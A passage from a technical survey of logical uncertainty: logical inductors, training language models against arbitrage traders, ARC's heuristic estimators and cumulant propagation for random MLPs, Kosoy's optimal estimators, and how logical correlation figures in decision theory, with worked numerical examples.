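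At these prices, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for $0, so it cannot profit. The exact prices may not be fractions, but fractions close enough to them satisfy step 4, and the algorithm can find some by trying one list of prices after another.

Suppose the firm contains only two traders and they trade in one sentence. At price p, an optimistic trader orders 0.9 − p shares and has a weight of ½. A pessimistic one orders 0.3 − p shares, where a negative order means a sale, and has a weight of ¼. The orders cancel when

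½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.7. The firm then buys a tenth of a share for the optimist and sells a tenth for the pessimist. If the sentence turns out to be true, the optimist's account gains 3 cents and the pessimist's loses 3 cents. A trader that keeps losing eventually uses up its budget, while one that keeps winning can place larger orders and so has more influence on later prices.

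A trader can trade without estimating whether a sentence is true. For example, it can look only for price differences between φ and "not not φ", buying the cheaper sentence and selling the other. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is an important difference from older methods that combine the forecasts of many experts, because each trader can correct one kind of inconsistency without predicting anything else.

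### Running time and what the theorems leave open

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but give no formula for it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. If the firm trades in 30 sentences, checking one list of prices by brute force can require going through more than a billion labellings. Even if prices came only in whole cents, there would be more than 10^60 possible lists, and step 4 requires greater precision every day.

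No computable function can give the number of days it takes for the price of a theorem to rise above a given level, such as 99%. Suppose a program could calculate such a deadline for every sentence and every level of confidence, correct whenever the sentence was a theorem. A second program could then search for a proof of φ in PA while checking the price of φ against these deadlines. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If not, the limiting price is below 1, so the price eventually fails to rise above some level by its deadline. The second program would therefore decide for every sentence whether PA proves it, which no program can do.

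The guarantees concern only the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, such as setting them all to 0 for the first million days, leaves it a logical inductor. A finite record of prices therefore isn't enough to tell whether an algorithm is a logical inductor, and the theory gives no way to judge whether the price of a particular sentence on a particular day is reasonable. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to act today on an unproved sentence.

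A user also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision, or on claims related to a particular problem such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that how it updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". They leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

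Garrabrant and colleagues defend the theory by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting observations, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can run that method exactly, but its idea of rewarding accurate predictors and penalising complicated ones is common in practical machine learning. They hope logical induction will play a similar role, and suggest trying it in a limited domain with very simple traders and an approximate way of finding prices. As of 2016, nobody had tested this approach.

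### Training language models against traders

Dragonevskiy (2026) tries a related idea on language models in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. The prices are the probabilities a model gives to "yes" or "true" when asked about a claim. A trader bets on a few logically related claims and looks for a profit that is guaranteed whichever of the claims are true. Training penalises the model by the size of that profit.

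This method borrows the idea of limited traders from logical induction, but little else. The trained bets involve only two prices, and the logical relation between the priced sentences immediately determines the guaranteed profit. The method therefore doesn't use a theorem prover or wait for proofs, and it doesn't teach a model to predict long computations. Dragonevskiy proposes that a model understands a set of words to the degree that such traders cannot profit from it, but adds that coherence is not enough for knowledge.

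Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. A trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 60 cents and pay out exactly 50 cents, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The other kind of bet uses two versions of the same question. If the model gives a claim 80% in one format and 60% in another, the trader can sell half a share at 80 cents a share and buy half a share at 60 cents a share, again gaining 10 cents.

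Correcting such inconsistencies can also make the probabilities more accurate. If a claim has probability 70% and its negation 50%, the nearest coherent probabilities are 60% and 40%. Moving to these lowers the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the claim is true and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to show that moving to the nearest coherent probabilities always improves this score.

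Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training can produce disagreements between formats. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each author writes 60% of their text in their own typical style and the rest in the other's. A model that predicts this text perfectly assigns the claim a probability of 60% in one style and 40% in the other. More text or a larger model would not remove the difference. The model is right to treat style as evidence about the author, but this is a fault when users expect the same answer however they phrase the question.

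The first experiment measured four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 per dollar staked for every model. The highest median was 0.024, which met the condition for abandoning the project. Dragonevskiy later found larger profits in the data from bets between an English and a Russian question format, averaging 0.151 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. Dragonevskiy then registered new predictions and trained models against bets on negations and differences in format.

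In the first training experiment, the trader's best bet at each step came from a formula. The method removed most of the inconsistencies in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but two of the four training runs produced useless answers that give a trader little to exploit. Some gave nearly every claim a probability of 50%, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

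The next experiment therefore added a Brier penalty for wrong probabilities on claims whose truth was known. A later test used this penalty without the trader. The profits below are guaranteed profits per dollar staked on claims that the models had not seen in training:

| Version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Median profit from negations | Mean profit from different formats |
|---|---|---|
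| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone did not reduce the disagreement between formats, so that improvement came from the trader. Both the penalty and the trader helped on negations. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly after training with the full method, compared with 83.2% after training on facts only, so the full method did not reduce accuracy. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard set beforehand.

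Another experiment replaced the formula with a small neural network that had to find profitable bets itself. The network divided its money between four genuine bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit, with no labels to tell them apart. By the end of training, it placed 75% of its money on genuine bets, up from about 50%. The language model trained against this network became about as consistent as the one trained against the formula.

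The results were less reliable for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training eliminated the measured profit from negations, but the disagreement between formats fell by a factor of 1.9, just short of the target of 2. In one of the four runs, accuracy on facts dropped to 51%. Dragonevskiy attributes the instability to training settings chosen for the smaller model.

In the original measurements, the larger model's probabilities had seemed almost perfectly coherent within a single format, but nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1. A model that is certain of everything can avoid these bets even when many of its answers are wrong. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent coherence was unjustified confidence, and that the method does nothing to stop models from making up facts.

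## Estimating an output without a proof

A program that counts the twin primes below 10^100 would never finish on any computer people could build. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A short calculation estimates the program's output at about 2.5 × 10^95, without proving anything. A bounded proof search cannot use such a calculation, and a logical inductor would rely on it only after a long record of success. Two research programmes study such estimates directly, without proofs or markets, and judge an estimate by how accurate it is for the computation it takes.

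### The presumption of independence

By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the frequencies for x and x + 2 suggests that both are prime for about one in every (ln x)² values of x. This treats the two events as independent, which nobody has shown.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from this step in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we know how likely A and B are but not how they are related, we estimate the probability of both as P(A) · P(B), and revise the estimate if we find a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the same rule in 2012.

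Adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs of twin primes. This sum treats the chances that x and x + 2 are prime as independent, but they are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x is a prime above 3, it leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 1 makes x + 2 divisible by 3. So x + 2 avoids the factor 3 only half the time, compared with two thirds for an ordinary number, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Similar corrections for 5, 7, 11 and so on get steadily smaller. All the corrections together, including those for 2 and 3, multiply the original estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,250 pairs. The true number is 8,169.

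The method can also fail badly. For x and x + 1, it again predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu stress that the method's probabilities allow for chance, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection.

By Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, the simplest independence argument gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. For n = 3, it wrongly gives a 100% chance, because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. Every large solution would have to come from a small one, and there are no small ones. The same argument does better with a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions,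 though very sparse ones. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988.

### A small circuit in numbers

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. They use an example with three input bits, and the following gates reproduce its behaviour:

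- a = z₁ OR z₂
- b = z₁ XOR z₃ (1 if exactly one of the two is 1)
- c = z₂ OR z₃
- d = a AND b
- e = c AND b
- output = d XOR e

If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, a and c are 1 with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/2. Then d and e are each 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability

3/8 · 5/8 + 5/8 · 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

The true probability is 2/8. The estimate is too high because d and e both depend on b. If b is 0, both are 0 and so is the output. If b is 1, the output is a XOR c, which is 1 with probability 3/8 if a and c are independent. Accounting for the shared dependence on b lowers the estimate to 1/2 · 3/8, or about 0.19.

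But a and c aren't independent either. When b is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so a and c differ if and only if z₂ is 0. That happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, which is exact. Trying all eight combinations of the three inputs would have been easier, but nobody could try every combination of 300 inputs, while someone might still find the important connections.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

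A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate, G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it has to be given the arguments. But it always returns a number, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator to have six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
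2. Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = a · G(X | Π) + b · G(Y | Π).
3. Estimates respect proofs. A proof that Y ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

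Properties 4 and 6 are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or connects two quantities.

In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple estimator takes the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that anyone has proved. It respects proofs but isn't linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) then each get an estimate of 1/2, so the estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of these products is 1 and the others are 0, so linear estimates would add up to 1.

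Another candidate, cumulant propagation, has every property except respect for proofs. It works through a calculation step by step, tracking cumulants, which are averages, covariances (measures of how strongly two quantities vary together) and their higher-order counterparts. To save work, it can track only the cumulants that appear in the arguments and set the others to zero.

That can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z. If we set it to zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

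1 + 4 + 1 − 4 · 0.9 − 4 · 0.9 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would throw information away and break linearity. In this case there is a better guess for the missing covariance, 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not know how to make such guesses efficiently for higher-order cumulants.

### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

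In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) report that an algorithm by Eric Neyman for estimating the outputs of Boolean circuits is linear and respects proofs. But uninformative arguments change its estimates, so these two properties aren't enough. The paper therefore proposes another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

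Suppose an estimator is given the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120 to estimate. Before any calculation, it assigns each digit an expected value of 4.5, so its estimate of the sum is 20 · 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 · 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has a proof for every digit, it returns the exact sum, 78.

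Before it receives the first proof, the estimator should put its own next estimate at 90. If it expected 90.5, it should already have moved there. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this property iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The law of iterated expectations in probability theory has the same form, and a logical inductor's prices approximately satisfy a similar condition. Under a second property, error orthogonality, the estimator's other estimates should not help predict its error either. If they did, adding a suitable multiple of one of them would improve the estimate.

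Neither property helps much in finding a good estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, without estimating anything else sensibly. Both properties also describe how G behaves on expressions that include its own code, which is hard to work out before anyone has written G.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried requiring an estimator's errors to average zero over a chosen distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple estimates. This failed too. For one simple problem about normally distributed variables, they showed that accurately combining such estimates with a linear formula is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For another problem, the accurate combination sometimes gave a negative estimate for a sum of products that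 couldn't be negative. The choice of distribution also seemed arbitrary. They still thought a good estimator should have unpredictable errors, but they had no definition that satisfied them.

### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

Searching for heuristic arguments makes sense only if such arguments usually exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. ARC is an AI safety research organisation, and its researchers have done most of the work on heuristic estimators.

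The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has about a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is therefore about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, that is less than 1 in 10^444.

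Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of text, called advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

Here "fast" and "reasonable" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, the advice would amount to a short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The weaker requirement lets the checker accept some circuits without the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Whether an input breaks the property depends only on its last 2n bits.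 There are 2^n settings of those bits that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of breaking the property. The expected number that break it is 1, so about 1/e, or 37%, of such circuits have the property. The checker has to accept that 37%. If the only explanation for the property is that the first n bits don't change, the checker will accept the other 63% too.

An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it partly because a checker could try a few random inputs and wouldn't need an explanation. In the current version, random inputs are little help because the inputs that break the property are so rare.

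A coincidence also has to be surprising given how many others might have happened. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, explains that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten of them will occur by chance and need no explanation.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. This makes the conjecture easier to use if it is true, but also gives it more ways to be false. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might change its research direction.

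### Estimating a neural network's output from its weights

ARC's more recent work aims to estimate a quantity at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, a goal that experiments can test. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes this as the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" algorithm, which works from the structure of the computation, can do so at least as well.

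The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, explains the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30 gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 numbers has 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar and gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts at 0, because there is no reason to expect either score more often, and treats the scores as independent. The 1,000 results then give information only about those numbers, so the estimate becomes 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

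The mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong if even numbers of factors were much more common than odd ones. The Alignment Research Center calls the independence of the scores unproven but notes that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved that hypothesis, so in the long run the average shrinks about as fast as it would if the scores were independent coin tosses.

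*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network, which were chosen at random, and must estimate the network's average output when the inputs are independent and normally distributed.

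Samples may be unnecessary, as in the case of a single unit with two inputs weighted 3 and 4. The weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average after ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3.

In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which approximates the sums' distribution by its cumulants up to some order K and carries these from layer to layer. For K = 2, this means tracking averages and covariances. Higher cumulants describe how the distribution departs from a normal one.

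For a fixed number of layers, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width (the number of units in each layer). To reach a small squared error ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Wu and colleagues proved this for networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, and tested the algorithm on ReLU networks.

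The tests used about 17 billion samples per network to measure the true averages. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

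A simple form of cumulant propagation makes errors that don't shrink as the network gets wider, because it mishandles cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. Wu and colleagues found this by analysing the errors mathematically, and an experiment without their corrections confirmed it. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not time. In the current code, some minor operations take up most of the running time.

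The advantage is clearest for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues changed the last function so that the output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a probability. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities around 1 in 570,000.

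This is why ARC is interested in AI safety applications. If a network does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, testers may never see it. But the results so far are for random networks, and trained networks have structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

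For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record new structure as training creates it and give that record to the estimator as advice. The finished weights alone might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. According to the account of ARC's work, the researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

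### Correct arguments chosen to mislead

A correct heuristic argument can move an estimator further from the truth, whereas a valid proof never makes a true conclusion less certain, whoever supplies it. Suppose Y is the sum of 100 numbers, half of them +1 and half −1, and the estimator starts at the correct value, 0. Someone who correctly calculates only the fifty positive numbers and presents the results as arguments moves the estimate to 50.

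Christiano and colleagues show that several obvious remedies fail. Adding more arguments may not help if the sum has infinitely many terms. In some sums with a finite total, the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so someone who presents terms selectively can always push the estimate higher. Hearing both sides may not help either. Suppose a third of the terms are +2 and the rest −1, with later terms counting for less. If each side in a debate reveals one term per turn, the side arguing for a high total gains more each time, and the estimate can grow without limit even though the true total is finite. Even proved upper and lower bounds on the answer don't always make the estimates converge.

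Their main reply is that an estimate is reasonable only if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. Otherwise, one should also consider how the arguments were chosen, as a juror should remember that a lawyer presents only favourable evidence. A heuristic estimator can't do this, because it receives the arguments without any information about where they came from. They also think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities such as these sums. They write that if it affected ordinary quantities too, it would call the entire project into question.

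In 2024, Christiano and colleagues suggested another partial remedy, surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for every calculation it contains. A list of fifty selected numbers would receive a much larger penalty than a short explanation of why most of the numbers are positive. This helps people search for good arguments, but a bad argument can still skew the estimate.

The objection is serious for an agent that takes arguments from others. Slepnev's program Q needed a self-fulfilling proof to make an agent choose the worse action, but an opponent can do the same to an agent that uses a heuristic estimator just by choosing which accurate calculations to show it.

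### The best estimate a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) avoids this problem by not using arguments. An estimator receives only a question and is judged by how well it does on average compared with every other fast program.

Kosoy begins with an example in which a car passes with the number 7614829 on its licence plate, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little over one in five, so the bet is worth taking. The number is 271 × 28,099, so anyone who took the bet would lose, but it was still a good bet for someone with time for only a few sums.

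To make this precise, let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. For each k, there is a probability distribution over questions, which usually get harder as k grows. An estimator P takes k and x and returns a number in a time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of (P(k, x) − f(x))² over the questions. P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

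where ε(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power.

The definition comes from a fact about conditional expectation. Suppose someone rolls a die and tells us only whether the result is odd or even. The best guess is 3 if it is odd (the average of 1, 3 and 5) and 4 if it is even. This rule has the smallest average squared error of any that use only this information. Kosoy replaces the limit on information with a limit on time, so the best guess comes from the fast program with the smallest error.

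One-way functions in cryptography are an example. They are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. For some of them, no fast program that sees the output can guess a certain bit of the input noticeably better than a coin toss. Always giving a probability of 1/2 that the bit is 1 is then optimal, with an average squared error of 1/4. Always giving 0.6 would raise the error to 0.26 if both values of the bit are equally common.

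Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. They are well calibrated, and the estimate that one of two mutually exclusive answers is correct is the sum of their separate estimates. If knowing the answer to one question doesn't help a fast program answer another, and vice versa, the estimate that both answers are yes is the product of the separate estimates. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

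Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on the problem and on what the estimator may use. With a slightly different standard for how small ε must be, Kosoy proves that one exists in two general cases:

- Every problem has one if the estimator also receives a short advice string that depends on k but not on the question. The advice is simply the best short program for questions of that size. But finding it may take a very long time, or be impossible for any program.
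- No special advice is needed if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, it is easy to choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask about a digit of the smaller one, even though someone who sees only the product may be unable to answer. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every short program on them, and uses the one with the smallest error.

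Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose each k has only one question, such as whether the last bit is 1 after 2^k rounds of a hash function. For any particular k, either "always answer 0" or "always answer 1" is perfect. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator would have to do as well as a program that receives the right choice as one bit of advice, so it would have to be almost perfect. If no fast program can predict the bits that well, no optimal estimator exists. The theory therefore can't justify the natural estimate of 1/2 for a single long computation, although it can for a large family of similar questions.

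### Guarantees for one program and for many

A proof in a sound system guarantees its conclusion about a particular program, but a bounded search may not find one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is a billion. These numbers have more than 400 million digits. The range should contain about 1,000 primes by the prime number theorem, and the researchers are confident that the true number is between 500 and 2,000. Proving this might require checking the numbers one by one.

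The guarantees for estimates hold only on average. If the algorithm of Wu and colleagues has an average squared error of ε² over random networks, at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, but the theorem gives no way to tell which ones. Kosoy's guarantee holds on average over questions, and only in the limit as k grows. A heuristic estimator for arbitrary expressions would have no such guarantee unless someone proved one.

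Averages give little protection if an opponent chooses the program. The diagonal program that defeats any fast predictor also works against a fast estimator, by outputting whichever answer the estimator assigns the lower probability. The squared error is always at least 1/4, so the estimator does no better on this program than a constant guess of 1/2. A proof search in a sound system can't be made to give a wrong answer this way because, like AntiBot's search, it finds no proof.

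## Logical correlation as provable implication and as conditional probability

Two programs can be certain to give the same answer even though neither affects the other. This kind of dependence is called logical correlation. It follows from what the two computations compute and needs no causal link. An agent has to reason about it when one of the computations is its own choice.

Suppose two agents, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Different programmers wrote A and B in different languages, but the programs compute the same function, so they always choose the same action. Each agent has the source code of both, but neither has time to run the other. A tries to determine whether it can rely on the sentence "if I cooperate, so does B". Researchers have interpreted this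 sentence in three ways.

### A theorem within the budget

On the proof-based account, the sentence is an implication in Peano arithmetic (PA). A proof that the two programs always agree establishes this implication and the matching one about defection. A can then prove that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. Unlike FairBot, it doesn't have to prove beforehand that B cooperates.

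Since PA is sound, a proof makes the link certain. But the account doesn't help an agent that falls just short of finding one. Suppose A can search proofs of up to a million symbols and the shortest proof of the implication has 1,000,001. If A takes the action with the highest payoff it can guarantee, it defects, because defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing. B does the same, and each gets 2 points less than if both had cooperated. Levine contrasts this all-or-nothing result with the graded confidence that an agent may need when it meets an unfamiliar program.

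More computation helps in some cases, but by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. TsviBT (2016) suggests in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* that this limit may matter less than it seems, since a reasoner might still work out most of what most programs do.

### A conditional probability

On the probabilistic account, the link comes in degrees. Let p be the probability that B cooperates given that A does, and q the probability that B cooperates given that A defects. The expected payoffs are:

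- for cooperating, 3p
- for defecting, 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Cooperating is better when p − q is greater than 1/3. If A thinks B will match its action with probability m, whichever action A takes, A should cooperate when m is greater than 2/3.

This way of choosing is what philosophers call evidential decision theory. The agent takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of their world. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about agents that resemble it, and cooperates with an exact copy.

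The strongest argument for this account is that A doesn't need the missing symbol. Suppose A and B play a series of games in which their programs take longer and longer to run. PA can prove each sentence "A and B act alike in game n", so the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if nobody could find the proof by then.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, object that conditional probabilities make some correlations look like reasons for action when they are not. Their example is the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so the standard evidential agent refrains, although refraining does not prevent the cancer. Defenders of evidential theory reply that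 an agent who has already noticed its desire to smoke learns nothing more by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents following the versions of the theory built on this reply also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

They want an agent to take account of its twin and ignore the lesion. They distinguish the two by what they call subjunctive dependence, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function. Two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so someone who sees one display can infer the other. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green.

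An agent that follows functional decision theory asks which output of its own decision function would lead to the best result. A imagines that the function it shares with B outputs "cooperate", and in that imagined situation B cooperates too. Formally, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here V is the payoff, P the agent's beliefs, x its observations, and G a graph showing which variables depend on which. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable and recalculates only the variables that depend on it.

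This calculation works only if the graph already has an arrow from the shared function to B's action. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how an agent should find such arrows. They would have preferred an operator that updates beliefs on any logical sentence, true or false, but they could not define one. They say the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their theory therefore explains how A should act on a link it already knows about, but A would still need a proof or an estimate to discover the link.

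### How much one computation tells about another

If the link comes in degrees, one would like to measure it. Meulemans and colleagues use a quantity from information theory. Let w be the agent's prior probability for its own policy π, for an environment ν that includes the other agents, or for both together. The degree of functional similarity is

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ].

The similarity between the same two programs can change with the probabilities A assigns to their actions. Suppose A gives a probability of 1/2 to "both cooperate" and 1/2 to "both defect". Each agent then has a probability of 1/2 of cooperating, and the similarity is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. If A treats the two actions as independent, the similarity is 0. It is also 0 if A is certain that both will cooperate, because log₂(1) = 0.

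Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the prior. They show that a prior favouring short descriptions makes the average similarity positive, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones. This gives A a good reason to expect some similarity before it has read B's code. If A were logically omniscient, it would have no uncertainty left for the measure to detect once it had read both programs.

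TsviBT proposed a measure of how much information one computation carries about another for a predictor that is not omniscient. The predictor has a list of outputs it knows and assigns probabilities to the others. The measure is the change in its probabilities for the second computation's output when the first computation's output is added to the list.

For example, let X and Y be unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and let Z output 1 if exactly one of them does. In ordinary information theory, Y alone carries no information about Z, because X is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a predictor with limited time that is given the value of Y can spend all its effort on X, and its probability for the correct value of Z might rise from 50% to 80%.

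This measure also depends on the predictor's information and computing power. A predictor that can compute Y unaided gains no information about Y from any other computation, even an exact copy. Giving the predictor a longer list of known outputs doesn't solve the problem, because the predictor needs more time to read it, which might be enough time to compute Y directly. TsviBT concluded that the proposal does not work as it stands.

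### A bet that never loses

Conditional probabilities also have their own version of the spurious-proof problem. A can be 99.9% sure that it and B will act alike, yet assign probability 0 to B cooperating given that A cooperates. This happens if A gives its own cooperation a probability of 0.1% and all of that 0.1% falls on the case in which B defects.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that a logical inductor can make this kind of mistake forever. Garrabrant's example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent may come to take the smaller of two bills. The same argument applies to A and B if they play repeatedly and choose by the inductor's prices:

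1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. Before each game, it bets that B will defect if A cooperates, and that B will defect if A defects.
3. No other trader can afford to move these prices much. A therefore expects about 0 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so it defects.
4. B computes the same function and defects too. The trader was right about what happens if A defects, and its bet about cooperation is void.
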